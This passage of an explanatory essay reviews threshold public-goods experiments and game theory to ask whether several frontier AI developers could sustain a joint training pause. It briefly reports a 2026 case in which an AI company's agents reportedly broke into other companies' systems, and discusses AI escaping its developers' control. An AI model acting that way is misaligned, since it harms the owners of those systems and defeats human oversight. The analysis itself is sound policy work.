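The average threshold may matter too. *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods with Uncertain Provision Threshold and Continuous Contribution* (2001) compared two average thresholds. According to the 2011 paper by Dannenberg and colleagues, it found that uncertainty helped cooperation when the average was high and hindered it when the average was low. They also cite Kotani and colleagues (2010), who found that moderate uncertainty could help but that high uncertainty was harmful.

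A similar game with 580 students in Vienna produced results that more directly challenge Barrett and Dannenberg's. When the threshold was known to be 150 tokens, six of ten groups succeeded. When it could be anywhere from 140 to 160, groups had an average 74 per cent chance of success, and when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they still had a 50 per cent chance. Average contributions were about the same in all three versions.

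The lower price of a contribution may be part of the explanation. The more expensive tokens in Vienna cost €0.50, half as much as the chips in Magdeburg. At that price, the same formula allows a range of about 33 tokens, so the theory predicts cooperation in the 140–160 version. The lower price can't explain the result for the 100–200 range, where a selfish player would still have done better not to contribute.

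The Vienna researchers point to a difference in how players treated their pledges. Their players contributed about as much as they had promised, even with an uncertain threshold, whereas those in Magdeburg broke most of their promises. The Magdeburg players had also played five practice games, in which they could see others breaking their word, while the Vienna players had no practice and no feedback. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the practice games. If it is right, a prisoner's dilemma is less damaging among people who trust one another's promises and have had no reason to stop trusting them.

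The same researchers found that uncertainty was very harmful when each player had to reach the threshold individually. This resembles a danger that five developers can avert only if each of them pauses for an unknown minimum number of months. Nine of ten groups succeeded when they knew that each player had to give 15 tokens. When the requirement could be anything from 10 to 20, the average chance of success was 15 per cent. In theory, cooperation is still an equilibrium under this uncertainty, because any player who gives less than the others lowers the whole group's chances. Most players gave 15 or more, but the 17 per cent who gave less ruined most groups' chances because the other players could not make up the shortfall.

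### Warnings and red lines

If uncertainty about a threshold prevents cooperation, better information might help restore cooperation. Scientists are looking for early-warning signals that a natural system is approaching a tipping point. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such a signal would help groups that had already started playing without one. In two versions of the six-player game, the researchers unexpectedly announced a narrower range for the threshold before round six of ten.

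| What players knew about the threshold | Average collected | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.4 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109.4 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124.2 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success rose from 42 to 61 per cent, but with ten groups per version this increase was not statistically significant. The less precise warning had no clear effect on contributions or the chance of success. Even after the more precise warning, only two of ten groups collected the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this required just $22 from each player instead of $20.

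Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does less damage in repeated games than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game, where almost no group facing a wide range of possible thresholds had any chance of success. The comparison is not quite fair because the ranges start at different points. A group that collects half of the average threshold has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the actual threshold when the range starts at zero, but no chance when it runs from 100 to 200.

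These players had no reason to doubt the experimenters, but developers or governments might well doubt a warning, and it can change their incentives only if they believe it. Suppose the five developers think that k could be anything from 1 to 5, and experts then announce that it is 3. If each developer thinks the experts are right with probability q and otherwise keeps its old view, the third pause is worth 4 + 16q, which is still only 4 if nobody believes the announcement.

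In this example, a joint pause of three requires only a little trust. It becomes an equilibrium once q reaches 1/16, because pausing was already almost worth its cost. If a pause cost 10, q would have to be at least 3/8.

A developer also needs some confidence that others will act on the announcement. If it is certain that k is 3, it should pause if it thinks there is at least a 25 per cent chance that exactly two others will pause. If it thinks the announcement has only a 10 per cent chance of being right, it needs to be 70 per cent confident that exactly two others will pause.

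Agreeing on a red line does not by itself convince governments that crossing it would bring disaster. In 2009, governments adopted the goal of keeping global warming below 2 °C and described it as the scientific view. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* suggests that negotiators wanted a limit based on science because nobody would have found a political one credible. But scientists had not identified 2 °C as the point where disaster begins, and within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5 °C instead. A government that doubts that disaster begins at the agreed limit has little reason to fear going slightly over it.

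Barrett and Dannenberg point out that signals from nature can be false alarms, fail to appear, or arrive too late for anyone to act. They recommend that countries add penalties of their own, like those in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The treaty restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so a free rider faces a definite loss wherever the natural threshold lies.

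## What helps groups reach the target, and what hinders them?

Even when everyone knows the threshold, group members have to decide who will contribute and trust one another to do it. Letting them talk to each other is one of the most successful methods experimenters have tried for making this easier.

### Naming exactly enough people

*The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) describes an experiment in which each member of a small group could give a fixed sum of money or keep it. The group received a reward if at least a specified number gave. Groups that could discuss the decision first worked out how many contributors they needed and agreed who would give. Van de Kragt and colleagues call this arrangement a minimal contributing set.

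Groups that did this always reached the threshold, with almost no wasted contributions. Groups that couldn't talk fell short 35 per cent of the time, and in slightly over half of their successes more people gave than necessary. So fewer than a third of these groups had exactly the right number of contributors.

For the five developers, naming a set means choosing one of the ten possible trios. Suppose A, B and C agree to pause while D and E race. If B and C keep their word, A knows it is pivotal: it gets 15 by pausing and 0 by racing. A can't count on D or E to step in, because they have no reason to pause once three others have promised to. A still has to trust B and C, but not very much. If each independently has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word, A has a 25 per cent chance of being pivotal, which is just enough to make pausing worthwhile.

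Adding a fourth developer as a reserve can undermine the agreement. If D also promised to pause, and each of the four thought the others more than about 90 per cent reliable, each would think its own pause so likely to be unnecessary that it would do better to race.

Van de Kragt and colleagues hypothesize that naming a set of contributors works because each member knows that their contribution is critical and can expect the others to know this too. Their data indicate that the arrangement made people feel less at risk and less torn about what they ought to do. But people who talk can also make promises and get to know one another, so comparing talking and silent groups doesn't separate these effects. The arrangement also depends on every named member being reasonable, which is less likely in a large group.

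D and E still end up with more than the three that pause, but if each of them put 3 into a fund for those three, all five would end up with 17. Players can get the same assurance more formally through conditional contracts, which bind those who sign only if enough others sign too, or through rules that set in advance who must yield.

### Pledges that nobody has to keep

Competitors can announce what they intend to do, as AI developers do in public statements, even if they cannot meet to divide the task. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested non-binding pledges in the collective-risk game with 240 students in Magdeburg. Groups of six had to collect €120 or face a 50 per cent chance of losing all their remaining money.

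Each player started with €40, but the computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it took €2 per round from everyone, which left each player with €34. In the unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones, leaving them with €28 and €40. Every group therefore had €36 in its account when players took over in round 4. In half the groups, players announced how much they planned to contribute, once before round 4 and again before the last three rounds.

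| Players' wealth | Pledges | Groups that succeeded | Average total in failing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 5 of 10 | €70.0 |
| Equal | Yes | 7 of 10 | €62.7 |
| Unequal | No | 2 of 10 | €95.5 |
| Unequal | Yes | 6 of 10 | €88.0 |

Overall, 13 of 20 groups reached the target with pledges and 7 of 20 without. Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of pledges dramatic, but with so few groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11 per cent of the time.

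Players mostly gave what they had pledged. In the last three rounds, the equal groups pledged an average of €29.60 and gave €30, while the unequal groups pledged €32.60 and gave €31.80.

Contributions in round 4 were similar with and without pledges, so pledges seem to have helped by sustaining contributions later in the game. In unequal groups without pledges, contributions of €4 became 21 per cent less common towards the end and contributions of nothing 32 per cent more common. In equal groups with pledges, contributions of €4 became 71 per cent more common, which made up for players who were giving less.

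Groups whose members kept their pledges were also more likely to succeed. A gap of €10 between a player's pledge and actual contributions over the seven free rounds was associated with a drop of about 40 percentage points in the chance of being in a successful group. It isn't clear which causes which. Broken pledges can make a group fail, but a player who expects the group to fail also has good reason to stop contributing.

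Pledges are less useful when nobody knows where the threshold lies. Most players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment broke their pledges under this uncertainty. In *Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2019), players in Seoul pledged before every decision but still contributed less when the threshold was uncertain. Those rounds always came last, however, so the order may explain part of the drop.

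Promises can remove doubt about what other players will do, but when the range of possible thresholds is wide, pausing may still not be worthwhile for a developer.

### Unequal wealth and fair shares

When wealth is unequal, players may disagree about what each of them owes. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, groups needed another €84 from round 4 onwards, or €14 per player. If everyone gave €14, the rich would keep €26, more than the €20 they could expect if nobody gave. The poor would keep €14, the same as they could expect if nobody gave. So everyone could gain only if the rich gave more than the poor. If the rich gave €20 each and the poor €8 each, every player would have contributed €20 over the whole game and would keep €20.

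In successful groups, both rich and poor players contributed an average of about €20 each in total. In failing groups, the poor contributed €18.17 each, including the €12 that the computer had taken, and the rich only €12.83.

After the game, 90 per cent of the poor players and 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should give more in the free rounds. Among the rich, 75 per cent agreed in successful groups and 53 per cent in failing ones. This fits the idea that a group needs a shared view of what is fair. But the players already knew whether their group had succeeded when they answered, and success may have made them more inclined to call their group's way of sharing the burden fair.

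Waichman and colleagues also expected inequality to reduce success, but found no sign that it did. They tested 85 groups of six students in Kiel and Rostock. The success rate was 38 per cent when all players were in the same position, and 57 per cent when half started with €48 and half with €32. It was 67 per cent when everyone started with €40 but some would lose 90 per cent of their savings in a disaster and others 60 per cent.

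When the poorer players also faced the heavier losses, the success rate was 59 per cent. This is surprising, because players who cared only about their average earnings would have given at most €19.20 each in that version, so six of them would have raised about €115, just short of the €120 target.

Waichman and colleagues also review earlier collective-risk experiments, including those by Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) and Brown and Kroll (2017). The table shows how often groups reached a known target.

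| Experiment | Equal wealth | Unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, no pledges | 50% | 20% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Brown and Kroll, risk depends on contributions | 25% | 55% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% |

I would not draw a general rule from these figures.

Success rates among equal players alone range from 25 to 87 per cent, so other features of the experiments clearly matter a lot. Even in Waichman and colleagues' data, only the difference between 38 and 67 per cent came close to statistical significance.

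The source of the inequality may be part of the explanation. In Tavoni and colleagues' game, it came from unequal past contributions, so players could disagree about whether those contributions should count. Waichman and colleagues gave players different amounts at the start, and three quarters of the successful groups in that version shared the cost roughly in proportion to wealth. This is a guess until someone compares the two kinds of inequality in a single experiment.

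Rich players could also make up for poor ones by giving €4 in a round instead of €2. The developers in the example can't do this, because one that is already pausing can't pause more to make up for one that isn't.

### Do early contributions persuade others?

In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, successful groups gave more early on. Their members gave an average of €1.92 in round 4, compared with €1.25 in failing groups. Rich players gave €3.17 in successful unequal groups and €2.06 in failing ones. The overall gap in round 4 was only about €4 per group, which members could easily have made up in the six remaining rounds. Tavoni and colleagues therefore conjecture that early contributions matter mainly as signals of commitment.

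The same pattern would appear if some groups happened to have more generous members, who gave more from the start and kept doing so. Evidence about expectations has a similar weakness. Kurzban et al. (2001) cite many experiments in which people who expected others to give more gave more themselves, but note that it is unclear which causes which.

A better test is to make players contribute earlier and see whether more groups succeed. The 2011 experiment with separate spending funds and endowments did this by requiring some groups to collect €60 by the end of round 5, on the way to €120 by the end of round 10. If a group missed the first target, there was a 20 per cent chance in each remaining round that every member would lose a tenth of their money.

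| Group | Reached €120 without the intermediate target | Reached €120 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Six rich players | All | All |
| Three rich and three poor | 60% | 67% |
| Six poor players | None | 3 of 9 |

The intermediate target had a strong effect on early contributions. Almost all the mixed groups met it, and their rich members gave more when the poor members gave less. But contributions fell after round 5, and the effect on final success was much weaker. Only about one more mixed group succeeded, and the three successes among poor groups could be due to chance.

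Wicker (2025), in *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics*, tested another way to encourage early contributions. In Tilburg, 300 people played in groups of five for nine rounds, with a 70 per cent chance of losing their savings if their group missed the target. In one version, contributions counted for one and a half times their value in the first three rounds and half their value in the last three. Players gave more early on, as expected, and earned more on average. The success rate was 63 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when all rounds counted equally, but the difference was not statistically significant.

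Neither experiment isolates the effect of early contributions as a signal, because both also changed the incentives. Wicker's version, for instance, made late rescues harder, which could have hidden a benefit from the better start. Still, if early contributions strongly encouraged other players, final success should have risen more clearly than it did.

### Giving up and falling short

A bad start can also discourage people. Of the eight equal groups that failed in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, six collected €70 or less, including the €36 from the computer. They seem to have given up early and gambled on keeping their money. Only two of the twelve unequal groups that failed collected so little. Most of the other ten were still trying to reach the target in the last rounds, so inequality appears to have reduced players' ability to coordinate rather than their willingness to pay.

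Giving up is rational once the target is out of reach, and 14 per cent of all players said hopelessness was their main motive in the last round. The data don't show whether low early contributions discouraged willing players or whether those groups had few willing players to begin with.

Resentment could make a group fail in the last round. Tavoni and colleagues imagine a group that has raised €108 before that round, when each player has €22 left. Four players give €2 each, so the other two must provide €4 between them. If one gives nothing, the other can save the group by giving €4 and will keep €18 for certain. Refusing leaves an even chance of keeping €22, which is worth €11 on average, but a player who hates being exploited might still refuse.

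This is a thought experiment, and it probably doesn't explain most of the failures. In all four versions, the failing groups fell short of the target by more than €24 on average, far too much for one more €4 contribution to make up the difference.

### Playing on behalf of others

The people who decide for a company or a country also have to satisfy those they represent. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) compared groups of six people playing for themselves, groups of 18 people playing for themselves, and groups of six representatives who each decided for a "country" of three people. There were 15 groups of each kind, and each group played three games with a 90 per cent risk of loss.

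In the first game, 60 per cent of the ordinary six-player groups reached the target, compared with 33 per cent of groups of the other two kinds. Representatives contributed less than people playing for themselves, and voters' preferences can't explain this because the computer had chosen the first representatives at random.

İriş and colleagues found that pressure from team members may reduce contributions more than being a delegate does. Four players, either individuals playing for themselves or elected delegates of three-person teams, needed to contribute 240 laboratory dollars together. Delegates who decided away from their teams gave about 17 less per group than individuals did, a difference that could be due to chance. When team members sat behind their delegate and sent suggestions, groups gave about 51 less. Delegates tended to follow the lower of the two suggestions they received.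 Team members were present and sent messages in the same condition, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Elections can make it harder for groups to reach the target. In Milinski and colleagues' experiment, the representatives who won re-election after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. Representatives who had given less than a fair share usually did so again after re-election, in 34 of 42 cases.

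Yet by the third game, fair representatives made up for the selfish ones in 10 of 15 groups. Fair players did the same in 13 of the six-player groups but in only 7 of the groups of 18. Milinski and colleagues describe the selfish players as extortioners because they consistently gave too little, and the others were better off paying the difference than letting the group fail. If two of six players give nothing, the other four can give €30 each and keep €10. If the four also give nothing, each can expect to keep only €4.

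Milinski and colleagues argue that selfish players pushed fair players to contribute more by holding firm. Fair players did give more from game to game while selfish players did not, but the fair players may have learned from earlier losses instead. The experimenters did not assign anyone to be selfish, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

The same tactic could work for developers if only a few use it. Suppose three of five must pause. If two convince the rest that they will race no matter what, the other three have a selfish reason to pause. If a third developer tries it too, the pause fails and all five lose the benefit.

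## Is a pause by several AI developers a threshold game?

In the running example, the players are five frontier developers, and holding back means pausing the training of more capable models. The example assumes that risk falls by 20 percentage points at once when a third developer pauses, that a developer that keeps racing takes nothing from those that pause, and that all five would rather pause together than race together. These assumptions are all open to dispute, and changing one can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a contest that no developer wants to stop.

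Most published models of AI races have only two players, usually the United States and China. With two players the threshold can only be one or two, so these models leave out cases like a pause that needs three of five developers. Their arguments about prizes and dangers still apply to companies.

### Does the danger fall in a step?

If the same 20 points were spread evenly over five pauses, a developer would gain 4 points and lose 5 by pausing, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

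Whether the danger falls evenly with each pause or all at once matters most when the danger is moderate. If five equal pauses removed 30 points in total, each would remove 6, and every developer would pause without any agreement. If they removed only 4 points in total, even a pause by all five would not be worth what each developer would give up. When the total is between 5 and 25 points, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma if each pause removes an equal share, and a threshold game if the whole reduction comes only once enough of them pause.

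The step doesn't have to be a cliff. The table shows three ways in which five pauses could remove the same 20 points.

| Pause | Even slope | Single step | Gradual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3rd | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 4th | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5th | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A developer gains from pausing only if its pause removes more than 5 points. With the gradual step, a pause by three developers is therefore an equilibrium, in which those three get 9 each and the two racers get 14 each. But this is too few pauses for the good of the group. A fourth pause would be worth 20 to all five developers together and a fifth would be worth 10, but each would be worth less than 5 to the developer making it.

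A real step could arise if only a few developers can soon reach a dangerous level of capability. Suppose three of the five could train a dangerous model within two years and the other two would need much longer. If all three leaders pause, the danger recedes for now, but any one of them can bring it back. The leaders therefore face a stag hunt. The other two benefit if the leaders pause, but pausing themselves would achieve nothing. There is no dispute about who should pause, but no other developer can take the place of a leader that refuses. Once a fourth developer can reach the dangerous level, four must pause.

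That could happen quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an argument that catching up with the leading models is easier than improving on them, partly because followers can train models on the leaders' outputs. The paper adds that companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing a model.

The same dependence could also make a pause by the leaders more effective. *America First*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that if Chinese developers advance mainly by learning from public American models, slowing the American models might slow everyone, without a treaty. Any American developer that kept releasing better models would still give the followers something to copy, so the largest drop in risk might come only when the last leader stopped. The post presents its suggestion as speculation and notes that Chinese developers have invented techniques that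 American ones now use. It also describes a scenario in which American companies slow their public releases while continuing to advance internally, which would hold back the followers but leave any danger from the leaders' own unreleased models.

There are also good reasons to expect a slope. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk of disaster rises gradually as the leading firm goes further above a safety threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. On that view, every bit of slowing helps. Some of the dangers they list would also build over time, such as repeated disruptions that weaken society or a slow transfer of decisions from people to AI systems. The case for a step is stronger for dangers that appear at a particular level of capability.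 Even then, as the experiments with unknown thresholds suggest, a step may not help much if developers know only vaguely where it is.

### Does racing bring a prize?

In the example, a developer that races only saves the cost of pausing. A real developer might also gain an advantage worth g, such as customers, staff or a technical lead over the developers that pause. When exactly three developers are pausing, each gets 15. If one of them races instead, the pause fails and that developer gets g, so it will keep pausing only if g is below 15. In general, g must be less than the benefit of the pause minus its cost.

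A much smaller prize is enough to prevent a pause if the developers have no agreement. If a racer gets a prize of g whatever the others do, pausing effectively costs 5 + g. The critical cost for three of five was 7.5, so once g exceeds 2.5, everybody races in the only symmetric equilibrium. With a prize between 2.5 and 15, three developers could keep an agreement to pause but would be unlikely to pause without one.

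A developer also loses more by pausing when more of its rivals race. If they all pause too, it loses time but keeps its place, while if it pauses alone, it may also lose customers and investors. Suppose each racer takes 2 from each developer that pauses.

| Other developers that pause | Cost of pausing | Gain from racing | Advantage of racing, before counting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
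| 2 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

As more rivals pause, a developer loses less by pausing but gains more by racing, at the same rate. The advantage of racing therefore stays at 13, which is less than the 20 that a decisive pause is worth, so a group of three can still sustain a pause. If each racer took 4 from each pauser instead, the advantage would be 21 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

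*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs with the same property. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe company earns 1 if its rival is also safe and 0.6 if its rival is unsafe. An unsafe company earns 2.4 if its rival is safe and 2 if its rival is also unsafe. Whatever its rival does, a company earns 1.4 more per round by choosing unsafe development.

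Other prizes are worth more when there are fewer racers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game in which the leading company takes a final prize, and companies that tie for the lead split it. If a prize of 30 were split equally among whichever of the five developers raced, a developer that left a pause of three would become the third racer and get 10, less than the 15 it would get by staying. But if all five had to pause, a developer that left would be the only racer and get the full 30. A winner-takes-all prize is therefore most damaging when a pause needs every developer.

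The argument that the real-world prize is very large starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. A country or company that controlled AGI could automate most labour and speed up research, including research on AI itself, so a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the end point a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

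They doubt that winning the race would bring such an advantage. The leader might need to be many levels of capability ahead, and rivals that anticipated this could steal its model, sabotage its project or attack its data centres. If AI began to improve itself very rapidly, the leader would be more likely to lose control of it, and then no one would collect the prize. They concede that none of this is conclusive.

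For companies, the prize is mostly commercial. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that access to data, talent and capital gives the first company a large advantage, and that a company that can't raise enough money for computing power may become obsolete. But Dasdan also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's early 2025 models as a sign that a leader's advantage may not last. A large prize might be worth less than 15 on the example's scale if it lasts six months, and far more if it locks in customers for decades.

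### Can one racer cause the disaster alone?

If one racer is enough to cause the disaster, all five developers must pause, so k = n. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes this assumption in a model of two countries. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either accelerates, both suffer the same loss from the added danger.

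Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. Before counting the shared danger, this raises its expected payoff by 16 (20 per cent of 80). If the danger lowers each country's payoff by more than 16, neither wants to accelerate while the other holds back, and they have a coordination problem. If it lowers payoffs by less than 16, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, since it will face the danger anyway.

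The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses a similar condition as a probability. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss if the winner loses control of its AI. A joint pause is stable if the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if D equals W, and 10 per cent if D is nine times W. The post is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

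According to the post, this limit doesn't depend on how bad losing the race is, because a side that breaks a joint pause has no competitor to lose to. A stable pause can still be hard to reach. The table applies this to the five developers when all of them must pause.

| Value of the racer's prize (g) | How likely each of the other four must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 93% |
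| 15 or more | No confidence is enough |

Whether one remaining racer is enough to cause a disaster depends on the danger. A single developer might lose control of a powerful model. But if the main problem is that closely matched rivals rush, the last racer could slow down without falling behind, and four pauses might be enough. The relevant group may also be larger than five. Dasdan counts universities, governments and open-source communities among the actors in AI development. If any of them could cause the disaster, a pause by five companies would not be enough.

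Each additional racer could also add danger, even after one has started. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results might change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. In the comments on the forum post, its author says that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, holding back might be the best choice even against a rival that is certain to race. This resembles the 30-point slope, where a player gains more from each pause than it gives up.

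### Do the players want a joint pause?

In a threshold game, the players must be better off with the shared good than without it. Suppose a developer thinks a successful pause would lower the risk by 4 points instead of 20. That developer would expect to lose 1 by joining, so it would have no reason to take part even if everyone else did.

Such disagreement matters less when not every developer has to pause. If three pauses are enough and two of the five developers are sceptics, the other three can still pause, and the sceptics' refusal even settles which three will pause. If all five must pause, one sceptic can prevent the group from reaching the threshold.

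Disagreement about the odds of disaster can also put players in different games. Suppose, in the two-sided race from the forum post, that winning is worth 3, losing −1 and disaster −9. If the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent, both sides prefer racing together to pausing together, which game theorists call Deadlock. Between 10 and 25 per cent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 25 per cent it is a stag hunt. Two governments that agree on every payoff could therefore still disagree about whether they have anything to negotiate, because one may put the chance of disaster below 10 per cent and the other above it.

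The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* also start as a Deadlock, because two unsafe companies earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each. But unsafe development carries a growing risk of losing everything, and joint safety becomes the better outcome once that risk can reach about 13 per cent. In this game, the risk falls only on the company that takes it, so one company's restraint does not make the other safer.

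A developer that expects to win may also prefer racing to pausing. Dasdan gives three replies: an uncontrolled AI would threaten the winner too, nobody can be sure of winning, and rivals may soon copy or steal whatever the winner has. Dasdan accepts that the argument holds only if the danger is serious enough to outweigh the prize and developers take that danger into account when they make decisions. The second condition seems weaker to Dasdan. An executive who believes the company's own safety methods will work may fear a rival's AI and still see little reason to pause.

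### Four readings of the same race

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual description of the developers' situation in public debate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied it in July 2026 to developers whose employees wanted to slow down but said that no company could do so alone. Dasdan makes the fullest case for it. If rivals hold back, a developer gains a lead by accelerating, and if they accelerate, it has to do the same to keep up. Dasdan considers this plausible but doesn't claim to have established it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* gives a darker version, in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

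A pause is a prisoner's dilemma only if a developer would want to race even when it knows that its rivals will stop. Fear that rivals will race is not enough, because players in a stag hunt can have it too.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. If states care most about survival, the danger of war or of losing control gives them a reason to avoid the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that one model can produce either kind of game, depending mainly on how much harm a loss of control would do.

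Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the case for racing and revise its payoffs in three steps. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| One side's payoff | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the value of a lead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
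| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma, because showing that a race would be terrible for everyone does not remove the temptation to race alone. That temptation depends on whether racing alone is better than joint restraint, and their argument is less secure on this point. Their final row is a stag hunt partly because they add the benefits of cooperation to the payoff from joint restraint, and some of those benefits would require working verification and enforcement. On the other hand, they leave the payoff from racing alone at 4 when they count the dangers of a race. If a lone racer could also lose control of its AI, that payoff should fall too, which would strengthen their case.

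The chicken reading is less common. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses chicken for brinkmanship, the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. An AI race would become chicken if joint racing were worse than letting a rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction might be much worse than domination by an adversary. If the risk of extinction lowered the "both race" payoff in the second row to −1, each side would give way to a rival that was certain to race, so each would want to seem certain to race. This holds only if giving way reduces the danger, because a side that stops alone gains nothing if a lone racer is as dangerous as two.

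Other people think the race is worth winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". *Please don't win the AI race* quotes President Trump's promise that America will win. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That warning is an argument against pausing alone, so someone could accept it and still want a joint pause.

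The strongest arguments for going faster also count against a joint pause. AI that does what people intend could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so any delay harms people. Safety researchers may also need advanced models, both to study and to help with their work. If so, a pause sacrifices more than 5 and removes less than 20 points of risk, and the benefit might no longer outweigh the loss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that better models can do little to speed up laws, treaties and public debate. They also argue that much safety research consists of looking for warning signs, which are of little use to a developer that isn't in a position to stop when it finds one.

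### What would tell the readings apart?

We can't tell from developers racing whether a pause is a threshold game, because everyone racing is an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, in a stag hunt, and in the example where three of five must pause. The developers may also be mistaken about which game they are in. *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares them to champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

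It would be more informative to know how a developer would respond if it were sure of what the others would do.

| Reading | Enough others will pause if it does | The others will race | It can choose a binding pause for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Accept |
| Three of five must pause | Pause if needed, otherwise race | Race | Accept |
| Stag hunt | Pause | Race | Accept |
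| Chicken | Race | Pause | Accept, unless it expects the others to give way |
| Race worth winning | Race | Race | Refuse |

Some of the payoffs behind these choices can be measured. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive said the company paused model training in 2026 after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems. If a developer loses few customers and staff during such a pause, the loss from pausing and the gain from racing are probably both small, at least for short pauses. It would also help to know whether rivals used the time to get ahead.

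To look for a threshold, researchers could track how far laggards trail the leaders and whether they slow down when the leaders release less. *America First* proposes measuring how much of each new non-American model derives from public American models. A high share would suggest that a few leaders can slow the whole field. If the laggards kept up their pace without new American models to learn from, a pause would need more members.

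Public statements are weaker evidence, because a developer that wants to win loses nothing by saying it would stop if everyone else did. Its response to inspections would be harder to fake. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who could question staff and examine hardware, which would make unapproved training runs very hard to hide. Proof that the others had stopped would be enough to keep a developer from racing in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would still gain by racing, so inspections would need to be backed by penalties. A developer that thought the race worth winning would have reason to oppose both the inspections and the penalties.

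## Can competing developers sustain a slowdown out of self-interest?

Players who face a prisoner's dilemma only once defect unless something outside the game penalises them. But AI developers can change their speed at any time and can see at least some of what their rivals are doing. If one speeds up, the others can follow, and that threat may be enough to keep them all slow.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

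In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that continually choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

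The firms face no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, rises or stays constant as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models remain risky until safety catches up.

At full speed, a firm raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

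Suppose α is 40 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, and the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, so g = 0.5, and the hazard is 15 per cent a year anywhere above the threshold. Both firms start exactly on it. If each had to choose a single speed forever, their payoffs, in multiples of current annual profit, would be:

| | Rival paces (speed 0.5) | Rival races (speed 1) |
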